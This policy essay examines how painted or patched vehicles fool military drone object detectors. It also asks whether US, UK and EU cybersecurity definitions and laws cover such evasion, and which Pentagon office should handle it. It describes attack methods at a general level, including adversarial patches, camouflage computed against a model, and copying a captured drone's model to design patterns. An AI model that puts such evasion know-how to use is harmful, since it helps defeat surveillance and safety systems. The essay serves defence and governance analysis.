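Another practical weakness of the guarantee is that working out which objects it covers requires knowing where they really are, so a drone in flight cannot tell whether the truck below is covered. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) addressed this for classifiers with a method that can certify an incoming picture even if it already contains a patch. On ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, the method correctly certified 35.1 percent of patched pictures. The patches were 16 pixels wide, which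 would be about half a percent of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. According to *CertMask* (2025), extending certified masking for classifiers to video and to patches of unknown size is still future work.

### What GARD produced

DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to seek defences that work against more than one known attack. It said existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance.

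GARD's best-known public results are tools for testing. When DARPA (2021) released them, it described Armory as a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and change the scenario. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started and GARD expanded. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the programme also produced APRICOT, a collection of pictures of patches in real scenes. Google Research added teaching materials for developers.

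DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that DARPA passed defensive capabilities from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, the programme's manager said the aim was to help developers "build systems that are defended", and that a related programme would deal more specifically with the military. Developers can now easily check a detector against many published attacks, but a detector that passes may still fail against a new attack computed by someone who has studied it.

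### Retraining as a race

Retraining usually helps once a defender has pictures of a new pattern. Retraining on a varied collection can also help some defences against patterns outside that collection, though not reliably. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on their large collection and tested them on two kinds of patch that it did not include. On one kind, average precision rose from 4 to 71 percent for SAC, but only from 18 to 22 percent for Adyolo.

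Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and gained most by reacting quickly. They estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks. Installing new software would take hours, but training people in new procedures could take weeks. The time needed to notice the attack is much harder to predict, and they say it depends partly on luck.

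Human review can shorten the time it takes to discover such a trick, provided analysts also check some video in which the software found nothing. Suppose one unflagged clip in 1,000 contains a painted truck and analysts check 200 randomly chosen clips a day. They would have an 18 percent chance of finding such a truck on any given day, and it would take them about five days on average. Checking 1,000 clips a day would cut the wait to about a day, but would use up much of the labour the software was meant to save. Analysts would probably do better to check clips from roads where trucks have recently burned, or where another sensor's readings conflict with the camera's.

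### How much danger remains

Zhang and colleagues give good reasons to think that published attacks overstate the threat. Besides the practical obstacles described above, they found that simpler methods often work better. In RAND's test on voice recordings, computed noise lowered a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler method, because the noise was designed to fool transcription software. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

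In 2020, Lohn thought defenders were losing. Attack tools had spread widely, and developers often could not fix the weaknesses as they would an ordinary software bug. An attacker could also copy a model without stealing its code, by recording enough of its inputs and outputs to train a close imitation. With a captured drone, engineers could do this in a workshop, even if its maker had encrypted the weights. They could show the drone printed patterns and watch how it responded. If they could see its confidence scores, they could use those scores to improve the patterns.

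Lohn also co-wrote the RAND study, which conflicts with his primer less than it appears to. The primer covers every kind of attack on machine learning, including those that start with a break-in, while the RAND team asked whether physical patterns could hide something from a well-equipped surveillance force. Both recommend backup systems and human oversight.

A printed pattern is unlikely to hide anything for long from such a force, which has several kinds of sensor and analysts who check unflagged video. A cheap attack drone with one camera and a small computer has far fewer of these protections. The truck's owner may also be satisfied with a brief success. If new paint gets supplies through for ten days before the other side retrains its detectors, he has lost little more than the price of the paint and can try another pattern.

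## What definitions of cybersecurity cover

Armed forces already have offices and mandatory checks for cybersecurity. How official texts define the term determines whether those offices should look for paint that fools a drone's detector or whether someone else has to.

One example is enough to compare the definitions below. A US drone searches a road with a camera and an onboard detector. The detector would mark a certain supply truck if it were plain green, but the truck's crew has repainted it, so the detector misses it. The example uses a US drone because most of the definitions are American.

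### The drone's computer is within the rules

These definitions still apply when the computer is part of a weapon. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, which contains the federal law on information security, defines "national security systems" to include any information system whose use involves "equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system". The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), the instruction that governs the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, applies to all of the department's information technology. It expressly includes hardware and software built into special-purpose systems, which describes a drone's detector well.

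When camouflage hides a truck from a machine vision system, it is unclear whether what happened to the computer falls under cybersecurity rules. Those rules exist to prevent certain kinds of harm, and failing to detect a truck may not be one of them.

### What the official texts say

The Committee on National Security Systems sets security rules for such systems. The 2015 edition of its glossary, CNSSI 4009, defines cybersecurity as the "prevention of damage to, protection of, and restoration of" computers and electronic communications, including the information in them, to ensure "availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality, and nonrepudiation". The Pentagon's instruction adopts the same definition from a 2008 presidential directive. *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*, a page from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, presents it as the official definition.

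This definition does not mention intruders or unauthorized access, so harm by any route could count if it damages the computer or one of the five properties. Integrity seems to be the only property the paint could have affected. Nobody read secret data, the camera and the detector kept running, nobody impersonated a user, and nobody falsely denied sending a message.

The U.S. Code defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It defines an incident as an event that jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates the law or a security policy. Its definition of information security puts more weight on permission, covering protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Of these six actions, only disruption might describe the effect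 of paint that fools a machine vision system.

Other definitions depend on where an action takes place. NIST's online glossary still lists an older definition of cybersecurity, the ability to defend "the use of cyberspace from cyber attacks". US joint doctrine, as the committee quotes it, defines a cyberspace attack as "cyberspace actions" that degrade, disrupt or destroy, or that manipulate something to cause a hidden or physical loss. The 2018 edition of the doctrine specifies actions taken in cyberspace. The paint's effect fits this definition well, because the operator loses a target without knowing it. But the crew's action took place outside cyberspace, which consists of networks, computers and embedded processors, because they painted a truck.

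The committee's definition of a "cyber incident" is narrower still, covering only actions taken "through the use of an information system or network". A mechanic who paints a pattern on with a roller uses neither. Engineers do use a computer to generate the pattern, but if that were enough to meet the definition, a leaflet produced on a computer would also count.

The same glossary defines a "cyberspace capability", which can be any technique "designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace". The drone's processor is part of cyberspace, so a pattern computed to change its output arguably qualifies, even though using the pattern would not clearly be a cyberspace attack. The committee took the glossary's entries from many documents, and the entries are not always consistent with each other.

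Britain's National Cyber Security Strategy of 2016 is somewhat broader. It defines cyber security as protecting information systems, their data and the services they provide from "unauthorised access, harm or misuse". A detector provides a service, and paint that makes it miss trucks could be said to harm that service. However, the strategy mainly addresses crime, espionage and sabotage carried out through computers.

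### The sensor tells the truth

Suppose an inspector recovers the drone after the flight and checks each stage between the truck and the missing box.

1. The camera recorded the light that reached it, stripes included, as accurately as it always does.
2. The frames reached the detector as the camera recorded them. Their checksums match (a checksum is a short number calculated from a file, which almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file).
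3. The code and weights are identical to the version that the Pentagon approved, and their digital signatures are valid.
4. The detector ran correctly. When the inspector runs the same frames through a second copy, it gives the truck the same score of 0.3.
5. The software discarded the box because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5, exactly as its designers intended.

Every component has passed its check, but the result is wrong because the picture shows a truck. The error comes from a mismatch between the scene and what the model learned in training. Since no component has changed, a check for changes cannot detect the error.

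Now suppose the truck is plain green and an intruder breaks into the drone's computer and edits the frames, replacing the truck with empty road. The operator again sees no box, and the army again loses a target. But this time the checksums do not match, and the computer's logs may show who logged in. The committee defines data integrity as the property that data "has not been altered in an unauthorized manner", whether in storage, during processing or in transit. The intruder violated data integrity, but the paint crew did not, because it changed the truck before any data existed.

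Encrypting the video link, signing the model's weights and restricting who can log in would all make the system harder to break into, but would not stop a painted pattern from fooling the model.

The U.S. Code's definition of integrity also includes authenticity. In the committee's glossary, authenticating data means confirming that it came from the claimed source. A drone's photograph of a dummy launcher is authentic in this sense, because it did come from the drone's camera.

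This argument applies only if the sensor works normally. After a laser attack on the lens, the inspector would find a fault at the first stage, and a cybersecurity office could reasonably treat the fault as a loss of availability.

### Whether integrity can include correct function

One reply is that the inspector should have checked whether the detector can still find trucks, which is what the army bought it to do. If an opponent can reliably prevent that, the system has lost its integrity in the ordinary sense of the word, even if every file is intact.

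The official texts give this reply some support. Alongside data integrity, the committee defines system integrity, which a system has when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner". A detector that overlooks a truck in plain view is arguably impaired. But the definition also requires that the system be "free from unauthorized manipulation of the system", and the crew manipulated only the truck. Perhaps a detector can be manipulated through its input, as a person can be by a lie, but the wording more naturally suggests tampering with the system itself.

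The glossary's second definition of spoofing, "the deliberate inducement of a user or resource to take incorrect action", fits better. A note gives mimicking as one form of it. This definition describes a decoy almost perfectly and a painted truck fairly well, but it does not require anyone to prevent spoofing.

The best support is in the Pentagon's instruction, which requires the department to manage and mitigate risks from "weaknesses or flaws inherent in the IT" and from faulty design. A detector's sensitivity to unusual paint is such a weakness, and it exists whether or not anybody has broken into the system. The instruction also calls for operational resilience, the ability to withstand or recover from an event that could stop a system from doing its job. However, its definition of integrity comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which uses the narrow wording of the U.S. Code.

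A broad reading also needs a limit. If any deliberately caused error counts as a loss of integrity, then putting a net over a truck or laying a smoke screen is a cybersecurity incident. One possible test is whether a competent person would find the truck in the same image. A good net may hide the truck from that person too, in which case the opponent has defeated the camera. If the person can plainly see a striped truck that the model misses, the weakness is in the model. By the same test, a dummy launcher that fools an analyst is ordinary deception, while one that fools only the software reveals a flaw in the software. None of these official texts contains such a test, and it would be harder to apply to radar images, which take training to read.

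"Intended function" is also hard to define, because nobody expects a detector to find every truck. Suppose the approved model finds 90 percent of plain trucks. Missing a single truck is then normal. But if the model finds only three of ten striped trucks, chance is a poor explanation, because a detector with a true rate of 90 percent and independent misses would do that badly about once in 100,000 tries. A loss of function can therefore be obvious from a count of several trucks even when no single miss reveals it, whereas one altered file is enough to reveal an intruder.

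The reply therefore shows that a cybersecurity office could treat the paint as its responsibility, mainly because the instruction covers inherent flaws, but not that it must do so. An official who prefers the narrow reading can cite the definition of integrity in the same document.

### Access and damage in the anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, punishes attackers and does not specify what the Pentagon must defend against. It is useful here because judges and scholars have had to work out what it means to access or damage a computer.

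One of its provisions applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. The painted truck falls outside this provision because its crew never enters the drone's computer and learns nothing from it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly, to mean reaching files, folders or databases that are off limits to the user.

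It is less clear whether another provision applies. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Damage means any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of a system, program, data or information. One could say that the truck transmits information to the camera as reflected light, but that again raises the question of whether fooling the system impairs its integrity.

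In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists, examined a similar case. The founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars mistake them for speed-limit signs, and someone is hurt. The team gave arguments for and against liability. The argument for it is that the altered sign sends information to the car and endangers the public. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court had already held that a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system counted as a transmission. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car and changing its firmware, the Act would almost certainly apply.

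Two arguments against liability are that the founder bypasses no security measure and that slightly changing a street scene is very different from sending a command to a computer. In another case, a man discovered that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court found that the machine was a protected computer but declined to call this hacking, because he had not circumvented any security protocol. Calo and colleagues concluded that the law is ambiguous.

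In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) compared eight kinds of attack on machine learning under the damage provision and the access provision, which courts then read in two different ways. They thought evasion was the only one that violated neither provision on any reading. Their attacker "only tricked" the model, without deleting or corrupting files or making the data less complete or usable.

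Their example was a paying customer who sends pictures to an online service. A truck crew has no account and has agreed to no terms of service, so the conclusion about access applies even more strongly to the truck. The conclusion about damage also applies, and *Van Buren*, which the Supreme Court decided the following year, supports it by describing damage under the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files.

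Their distinction between attacks is not entirely convincing, though. They thought an attacker would probably cause damage by reprogramming a model, which means sending it specially designed inputs that make it do a different job, such as counting squares. Reprogramming also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if it impairs a system's integrity, it is hard to see why making a detector overlook a truck does not.

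There are good reasons to keep a criminal law on hacking narrow. Calo and colleagues worried that if altering a stop sign is hacking, wearing make-up that defeats face recognition might be too, and that researchers who test systems for such weaknesses could face prosecution. But under a narrow law, companies may see no duty to build systems that resist trickery. Calo and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could treat poor resistance to known tricks as a separate kind of unfair practice, without having to decide whether tricking a machine is hacking.

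A defence ministry could likewise require a detector to work against vehicles painted to fool it, without calling the paint a cyberattack. This would avoid the difficulties with criminal liability, because the requirement would bind the buyer and the manufacturer, not the truck's crew.

### The painted truck, clause by clause

In the table, "covered" means that the words apply to the painted truck and "not covered" that they do not.

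| Text | Operative words | Painted truck |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems and Department of Defense, cybersecurity | Protecting computers to ensure "integrity" and four other properties | Arguable, depending on what integrity means |
| U.S. Code, integrity | "improper information modification or destruction" | Not covered, since no information changed |
| U.S. Code, incident | Jeopardizes integrity, confidentiality or availability | Arguable, but weak given the Code's own definition of integrity |
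| U.S. Code, information security | "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption" | Arguable for disruption only |
| Committee on National Security Systems, cyber incident | "through the use of an information system or network" | Not covered, since the crew used paint |
| US joint doctrine, cyberspace attack | "cyberspace actions" that cause denial | Not covered, although the effect fits |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, access | "accesses a computer without authorization" | Not covered |
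| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage | "impairment to the integrity or availability" | Arguable, but probably not covered |
| British strategy, cyber security | "unauthorised access, harm or misuse" | Arguable, as harm to a service |
| Committee on National Security Systems, system integrity | "performs its intended function" and is free from manipulation | Arguable, since the crew did not touch the system |
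| Committee on National Security Systems, spoofing | Inducing a resource "to take incorrect action" | Covered, but the entry imposes no duty |
| Department of Defense, policy on risk | "weaknesses or flaws inherent in the IT" | Covered |

The clauses that clearly exclude the truck specify a method or an object, such as access, a network or modified information, while those that cover it concern a weakness or a result. A broken lock or an altered file can be checked against a fixed standard, but a detector's weakness shows up only when someone tries to exploit it.

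### Specialists who already include it

Many specialists in AI security would find the narrow reading odd, since they have treated evasion as a security problem for years. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, CERT, a federally funded US centre that studies computer attacks, issued a general notice that most machine-learning classifiers are vulnerable to manipulated inputs. Two researchers also copied the model behind a commercial email filter, worked out which messages would get past it, and sent them. The flaw was added to the US National Vulnerability Database, where companies look up defects in their software.

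NIST's current taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal. It classifies evasion as a violation of integrity, meaning the integrity of the model's output, and discusses physical examples such as printed spectacle frames and altered road signs. A painted truck belongs in the same category. The result differs under the U.S. Code because NIST's researchers judge integrity by whether the output is right, while the Code's test is whether somebody has changed the information.

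Lohn's primer for policymakers merges the two senses. It groups evasion with poisoning as attacks on integrity, which it describes as altering data so that machines make errors. That description fits his doctored photograph of a university building but not a camouflaged truck, whose owner alters no data. Lohn plainly meant to include such cases, though, because he compares having a copy of the target model to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. He also warns that attacks needing little or no access give defenders fewer chances to notice them.

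MITRE's ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI mentioned earlier, follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of network intrusions, so security staff can look up a printed pattern much as they would a stolen password. A truck crew has "access" under ATLAS's ranking of access simply by driving where the camera is looking, but it has none under the anti-hacking law. The two meanings could easily mislead an official who moves from one to the other.

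An ATLAS case study describes how MITRE's own red team fooled a commercial face-identification service with a physical pattern. The team also used valid accounts and sent commands to the service, so the attack combined a physical trick with ordinary computer access, whereas the painted truck relies on the physical trick alone.

In *SAFE-AI*, another MITRE publication, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) try to make ATLAS usable for security assessors. They match its threats to the controls in NIST's catalogue, from which US federal agencies choose their safeguards. They list adversarial inputs among the main attacks on AI and warn that assessors trained on conventional systems may overlook threats specific to AI. They also note that NIST had not yet revised its catalogue to deal with these threats. NIST proposed tailored sets of controls for AI in August 2025, and the Pentagon has its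 own guide to AI cybersecurity.

Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements: its environment, platform, model and data. Every risk has to be dealt with under at least one of them. But "environment" means infrastructure, networks, computing and storage, and "data" means the examples used for training and tuning. The road, the truck and the live video have no element of their own. An assessor could deal with the paint under "model", which receives the input, but only if they thought of the paint themselves.

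Some specialists prefer to treat operational cybersecurity and adversarial AI as separate subjects. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia, a US national laboratory, deliberately separates them. The survey covers models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. It describes evasion briefly as background, then turns to dangers such as malicious code hidden in downloaded models. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site.

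Their practical argument is that academic work on adversarial AI often ignores operating conditions and may fail in the real world, and that an attacker who already has access to a system usually has easier ways to disrupt its AI. The field trials described earlier support the first point. The second does not apply to the painted truck, because its crew has no access to the system and no easier way to disrupt its AI.

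Smith and Ingram recognize that attackers inside a network may now want the same results as those who craft misleading inputs, such as a less accurate model or a flood of false alarms. They say conventional security assessments often miss this. But an assessor who worked through their five components would examine the whole drone without checking anything on the road.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

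The European Union has gone further than these voluntary guides by addressing evasion in law. Article 15 of its AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by use. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

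The painted truck would fit this wording almost exactly. The crew is a third party that the drone's owner has not authorised, and it changes the detector's output by exploiting a vulnerability. No break-in is needed, because "unauthorised" describes the person rather than a way of getting into the computer. Altering the output is enough, even though the frames and weights are intact.

The article treats accidental failures separately, under robustness, which requires a system to cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. If a detector missed a white truck against a bright sky, that would be a robustness failure, unless somebody had painted the truck white to cause the miss, in which case it would fall under cybersecurity. An engineer might fix both with the same retraining, but would have to consider an opponent only in the second case.

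However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15 places no duty on the drone's maker or the army that uses it. The article still shows that lawmakers can define cybersecurity broadly enough to include misleading inputs. If the maker also sold the detector for a civilian use that counted as high-risk, Article 15 might require it to protect that version against painted vehicles.

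## Who is responsible inside a defence ministry

The Pentagon's cybersecurity instruction covers flaws inherent in its computers, so officials could treat a detector's failure to mark painted trucks as a cybersecurity problem. The documents that divide up the work determine whether any particular official has to. One of these is the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), from the office of the Chief Information Officer, who sets the department's computing and cybersecurity policy. The guide applies to every AI system the department operates, including those in weapons.

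The guide is mostly advice. Every system needs an authorization before it can operate, but each military organisation chooses which of the suggested safeguards to apply. The guide does not apply retroactively, but owners of drones already in service should use it when they update the software and in yearly reviews. The DoD CIO's online library still lists it, now under the department's newer name, the Department of War.

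### Where the guide puts evasion

Section 3.1.2 of the guide lists evasion among the threats to the "infrastructure layer" for development, meaning the computers and networks on which engineers train a model. This is an odd place for it, since attackers normally evade a model after deployment. The other threats listed are unauthorized access, injection attacks, attacks that exploit access to the training data, and attempts to work out which examples that data contained. The remedies that follow mainly concern access, and include authentication, audit logs and other controls that protect information from "unauthorized disclosure, access, or modification". These controls make it harder to steal or corrupt a model, but they don't stop a crew from painting its own truck to evade one.

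Appendix B pairs lists of threats with lists of controls (safeguards from a standard catalogue). Evasion is missing from the threats to development, even though section 3.1.2 includes it. It is one of 23 threats listed for systems in use, and one of three that monitoring should deal with. The list for systems in use also contains "Physical Environment Access", the MITRE ATLAS entry that describes the truck crew's position, so the compilers had the right category available.

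However, they matched the controls to each list as a whole, not to individual threats, so a reader cannot tell which ones they meant for evasion. The table for systems in use has 122 entries, and 40 of them belong to the access control group or the identification and authentication group. The entries below seem most likely to affect a painted truck.

| Control | What it requires | Effect on a painted truck |
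|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Checking that inputs have the expected format and values | Usually none, because the camera sends a normal video frame. Software that looks for patches might count as validation on a broad reading |
| Output filtering | Checking that outputs are of the expected kind | None, because a road with no boxes on it is a normal output |
| Failing in a known state | Returning to a defined condition after a failure | None, because the software registers no failure |
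| Physical access authorization | Limiting who can enter a facility | None, because the truck is on a road that the opponent holds |
| Protection of stored data | Encrypting files, including those of the model | Indirect. It could stop an opponent who captures a drone from extracting the weights and computing a pattern against them |
| Staff training | Teaching users about threats | Some, if operators learn to look for vehicles that the software has not marked |
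| Continuous monitoring and incident monitoring | Tracking the system's condition and recording incidents | Some, if somebody also counts the trucks by another method |

Encryption could help only against computed patterns, since improvised stripes need no knowledge of the weights.

Monitoring could show that something is wrong without showing what. Suppose a detector normally marks about 40 trucks a night on one road, and the opponent paints three trucks in ten with a pattern that hides them completely. The nightly count would fall to about 28. One such night could be chance, but a week with 196 detections instead of 280 probably isn't. A fuel shortage or a damaged bridge could cause the same fall, so somebody would still have to look at the video. The guide recommends trend analysis as part of monitoring, but only for the infrastructure layer, not the model.

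Penetration testing, threat modelling and developer testing are the controls most likely to lead someone to test a vision system by painting a truck and filming it. All three are in the appendix's table for development, which omits evasion from its list of threats. An assessor who used only the appendix could therefore complete all three without considering whether paint could fool the system.

### Passages that go further

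Other parts of the guide support a broader reading. It takes most of its threats from ATLAS and refers readers to it for details, so an assessor who looked up evasion there would soon find printed patterns and disguises. The guide also describes the appendix as a starting point, not a complete analysis.

The guide requires AI models to be "free of exploitable vulnerabilities and to function as expected and designed". A detector that reliably misses striped trucks arguably fails both requirements. The passage on monitoring mentions deviations from trained behaviour, adversarial inputs and "chaff data" meant to influence a system's outputs, a term that could reasonably cover a field of dummy launchers.

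The guide also calls for testing in a contested environment that represents real operations, which could include an opponent who paints vehicles. But this requirement appears in a passage about buying AI systems, after a list of threats such as poisoned datasets and compromised hardware. The same sentence says that trust in the supply chain can mitigate most of these threats. A programme manager could meet the requirement as written with a test in which the opponent attacks only the computers.

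### Who answers for performance

The guide leaves expectations for how well an AI system should perform to the individual services and agencies and to the Responsible AI Toolkit of the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who heads the Pentagon's AI office. It adds that this office and system owners will probably need to set standards for how often to check a model's performance and how far that performance can fall.

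An authorizing official decides whether a system may operate, after reviewing the evidence, and accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. According to the guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This is sensible because an official trained to judge network security may not know whether finding 90 percent of trucks is good, and holding that official responsible for the figure would not improve the detector.

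The authorizing official's decision depends heavily on what other people put in the file. Suppose the file for a new drone contains a clean software scan, intact signatures and a test in which the detector found 90 percent of plain trucks. The official can approve the drone without anyone having considered whether paint could fool the detector. If the file also contained a test in which the detector found only 30 percent of painted trucks, the official would have to weigh that result and could refuse approval or limit the drone's use. The guide calls for the model's test results to be in the file but does not specify a test with painted vehicles.

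The AI office is only a partly separate route, because the resources on the CDAO website include the Pentagon's cybersecurity risk framework and several guides to getting an authorization. Each office relies partly on the other's material. The guide lists seven groups that share the work of developing a model, from data scientists and cybersecurity teams to lawyers and end users. None is assigned to study an opponent's camouflage. The end users' listed duty is to follow laws, policies and responsible AI practices, and it doesn't include reporting a model's errors.

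### One report, step by step

Suppose a sergeant in a US drone unit reviews a night's video and sees ten striped trucks on a road, of which the detector marked only three. It usually marks nine in ten plain trucks. The sergeant writes a report and attaches the frames but, because the work is divided this way, has to decide where to send it.

The cyber staff would probably look first for an intruder. They would find intact files and no strange logins. They could then close the case, because the Committee on National Security Systems' definition of a cyber incident requires the use of an information system or network. The sergeant could object that the guide lists incident monitoring among its controls for evasion. That might persuade them to keep a record, but it would not oblige anyone to improve the detector.

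The sergeant could also report the weakness as a software vulnerability. Security staff usually refer to these by their numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws. The guide tells teams to scan for CVEs and includes them in what an authorizing official needs to know. The email filter described earlier is a precedent for listing a weakness in a machine-learning model.

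A public catalogue is a poor place for this report, however, because the opponent could read an entry and learn that the paint works. Scanners also look for flaws already listed, so they would miss the next pattern. The catalogue is also a civilian system. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write into law the role of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. A classified list of weaknesses in military detectors would avoid publicity, but it would need an office to run it.

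Responsibility for retraining is clearer, at least on paper. Under the guide, teams should define the conditions for retraining before a model enters service. The guide refers them to the AI office's toolkit for a chart of who is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted and informed. A well-prepared programme might therefore have already assigned someone to the task. If nobody had anticipated paint as a reason to retrain, the request would probably go to the programme office, which buys the drone and manages the manufacturer's contract. That office would need pictures of striped trucks, money for the work and assurance that the new model still detects plain ones.

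Cybersecurity staff would then assess the retrained model. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require reauthorizing the whole system, though the authorizing official has the final say. This helps because RAND researchers estimated that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop, and a full authorization could add considerably to that. A yearly review of controls would be much too slow, because the opponent can change the paint in an afternoon.

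Other units need a warning in the meantime. U.S. Cyber Command distributes alerts about vulnerabilities, and system owners are supposed to install the matching software patches. Until a retrained model exists, they have nothing to install. Drone operators most need the warning, because they could watch the video more closely. Intelligence staff would normally circulate pictures of new enemy camouflage, but an analyst who can see the stripes clearly may not realise that they fool the detector, and may have no reason to send the pictures to its makers.

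The report could get through every stage if the right people happened to know each other. The sergeant's commander might call the programme office, which might call the manufacturer. But without a standing procedure, a second unit with a different drone could discover the same problem weeks later and have to start again.

### Five possible owners

The table's entries for camouflage and intelligence staff are based on what such staff normally do, because the guide gives neither group a role in dealing with painted vehicles. Its only request to the intelligence community is to judge whether an AI system gives US forces a technical advantage worth protecting.

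| Candidate | Mandate | Useful skills | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber staff | Protect systems and networks, and assess the security of models | Thinking like an attacker, investigating incidents and sending alerts | Vehicles, paint and knowledge of camouflage, and a clear duty when files and logs are intact |
| AI office | Set policy and publish guidance on responsible AI, including performance | Machine learning and the evaluation of models | Direct control over each weapon's contract, and regular contact with units at the front |
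| Programme office | Buy a weapon, set its requirements and pay for changes | Detailed knowledge of the detector and a working relationship with its maker | A view of other programmes' detectors, and a strong incentive to look for expensive faults |
| Camouflage and deception staff | Hide their own side's forces and mislead the opponent | Materials, decoys and how vehicles look from the air | Access to their own side's detectors, and authority over software |
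| Intelligence staff | Follow the opponent's equipment and methods | Finding new paint schemes early and recognising vehicles under them | Data on what the detector misses, and authority to order retraining |

Each of these offices could do part of the job well. Camouflage staff could paint a test truck far more convincingly than a cyber team, but would need the programme office to run the detector on the video. Because they normally work on defeating enemy sensors, they might learn how to fool a US detector and treat this as useful knowledge about detectors in general rather than a fault to report.

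The problem may not need a separate owner. Dust, fog and low sun also make detectors fail, and no ministry has an office for each. Programme offices write requirements for these conditions and test against them. Paint differs because an opponent chooses it and changes it after seeing the results. A requirement written when the army buys the drone can cover the stripes known at that time, but somebody has to keep watching for new ones and tell the drone's makers about them. Several offices could still share this work if each knew what to hand over and to whom.

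Making one group responsible would also cause problems. If cyber staff had the duty, programme managers might assume that an approved security file covered the risk. If each programme office had it, ten drones with closely related detectors might have ten separate procedures, and a pattern that fooled all of them would look like ten unrelated faults.

### What has changed since the guide

The Pentagon has since introduced the Cyber Security Risk Management Construct, a new approach to cybersecurity risk that it describes as relying on automation, continuous monitoring and resilience. Its principles include "threat-informed testing", under which a tester could include striped trucks because they are a known threat. But automated monitoring of a drone's computer would find nothing wrong with it, and the principle does not specify which office should provide the painted trucks for testing.

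Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy through a yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* gives deadlines of 180 days for the policy and 31 August 2026 for a report to Congress. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), the threats the policy must address include model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. These threats mostly concern chatbots and stolen or altered models. The policy must also include standards for testing the "integrity and resilience" of AI systems, which could cover paint that fools a vision model if the policy's writers interpret "integrity" broadly.

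Another provision concerns the AI that the Pentagon buys. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists supply chains, adversarial tampering and data theft among the risks it covers. The provision's title refers to "physical and cybersecurity" requirements, but physical security in such rules usually means protecting buildings and equipment, not checking what a camera will see. The first progress report was due in mid-June 2026, and *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted in July that the deadline had passed.

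The act's most promising provision for dealing with painted trucks created a team from several offices to oversee the assessment of AI models. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the team has until June 2027 to complete a framework with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. Because the framework covers both performance and security, a test with painted vehicles would fit in it without anyone having to decide whether paint is a cyberattack. The provision does not guarantee such a test, and an analysis in Lawfare suggests that the Pentagon may carry out the framework with less emphasis on safety than the law's wording implies.

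In Britain, by contrast, the defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has defence organisations appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Because the post covers AI, it avoids the argument over whether paint that fools a sensor is a cybersecurity matter, but the officer would still depend on other staff for pictures of enemy vehicles and for test sites. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military projects, can analyse the risks of AI for them, but it cannot assign duties inside a national ministry. Each government would have to turn any such analysis into its own orders.

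### A proposed reporting programme

The clearest answer to the sergeant's problem is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which a subcommittee published in May 2026. It proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. An incident would include any event in which an AI system "materially degrades mission performance or reliability" in real or realistic conditions. A vulnerability would include an exploitable weakness that could materially affect performance. Neither definition requires unauthorized access or an altered file, so both would probably cover a detector that finds only three in ten striped trucks.

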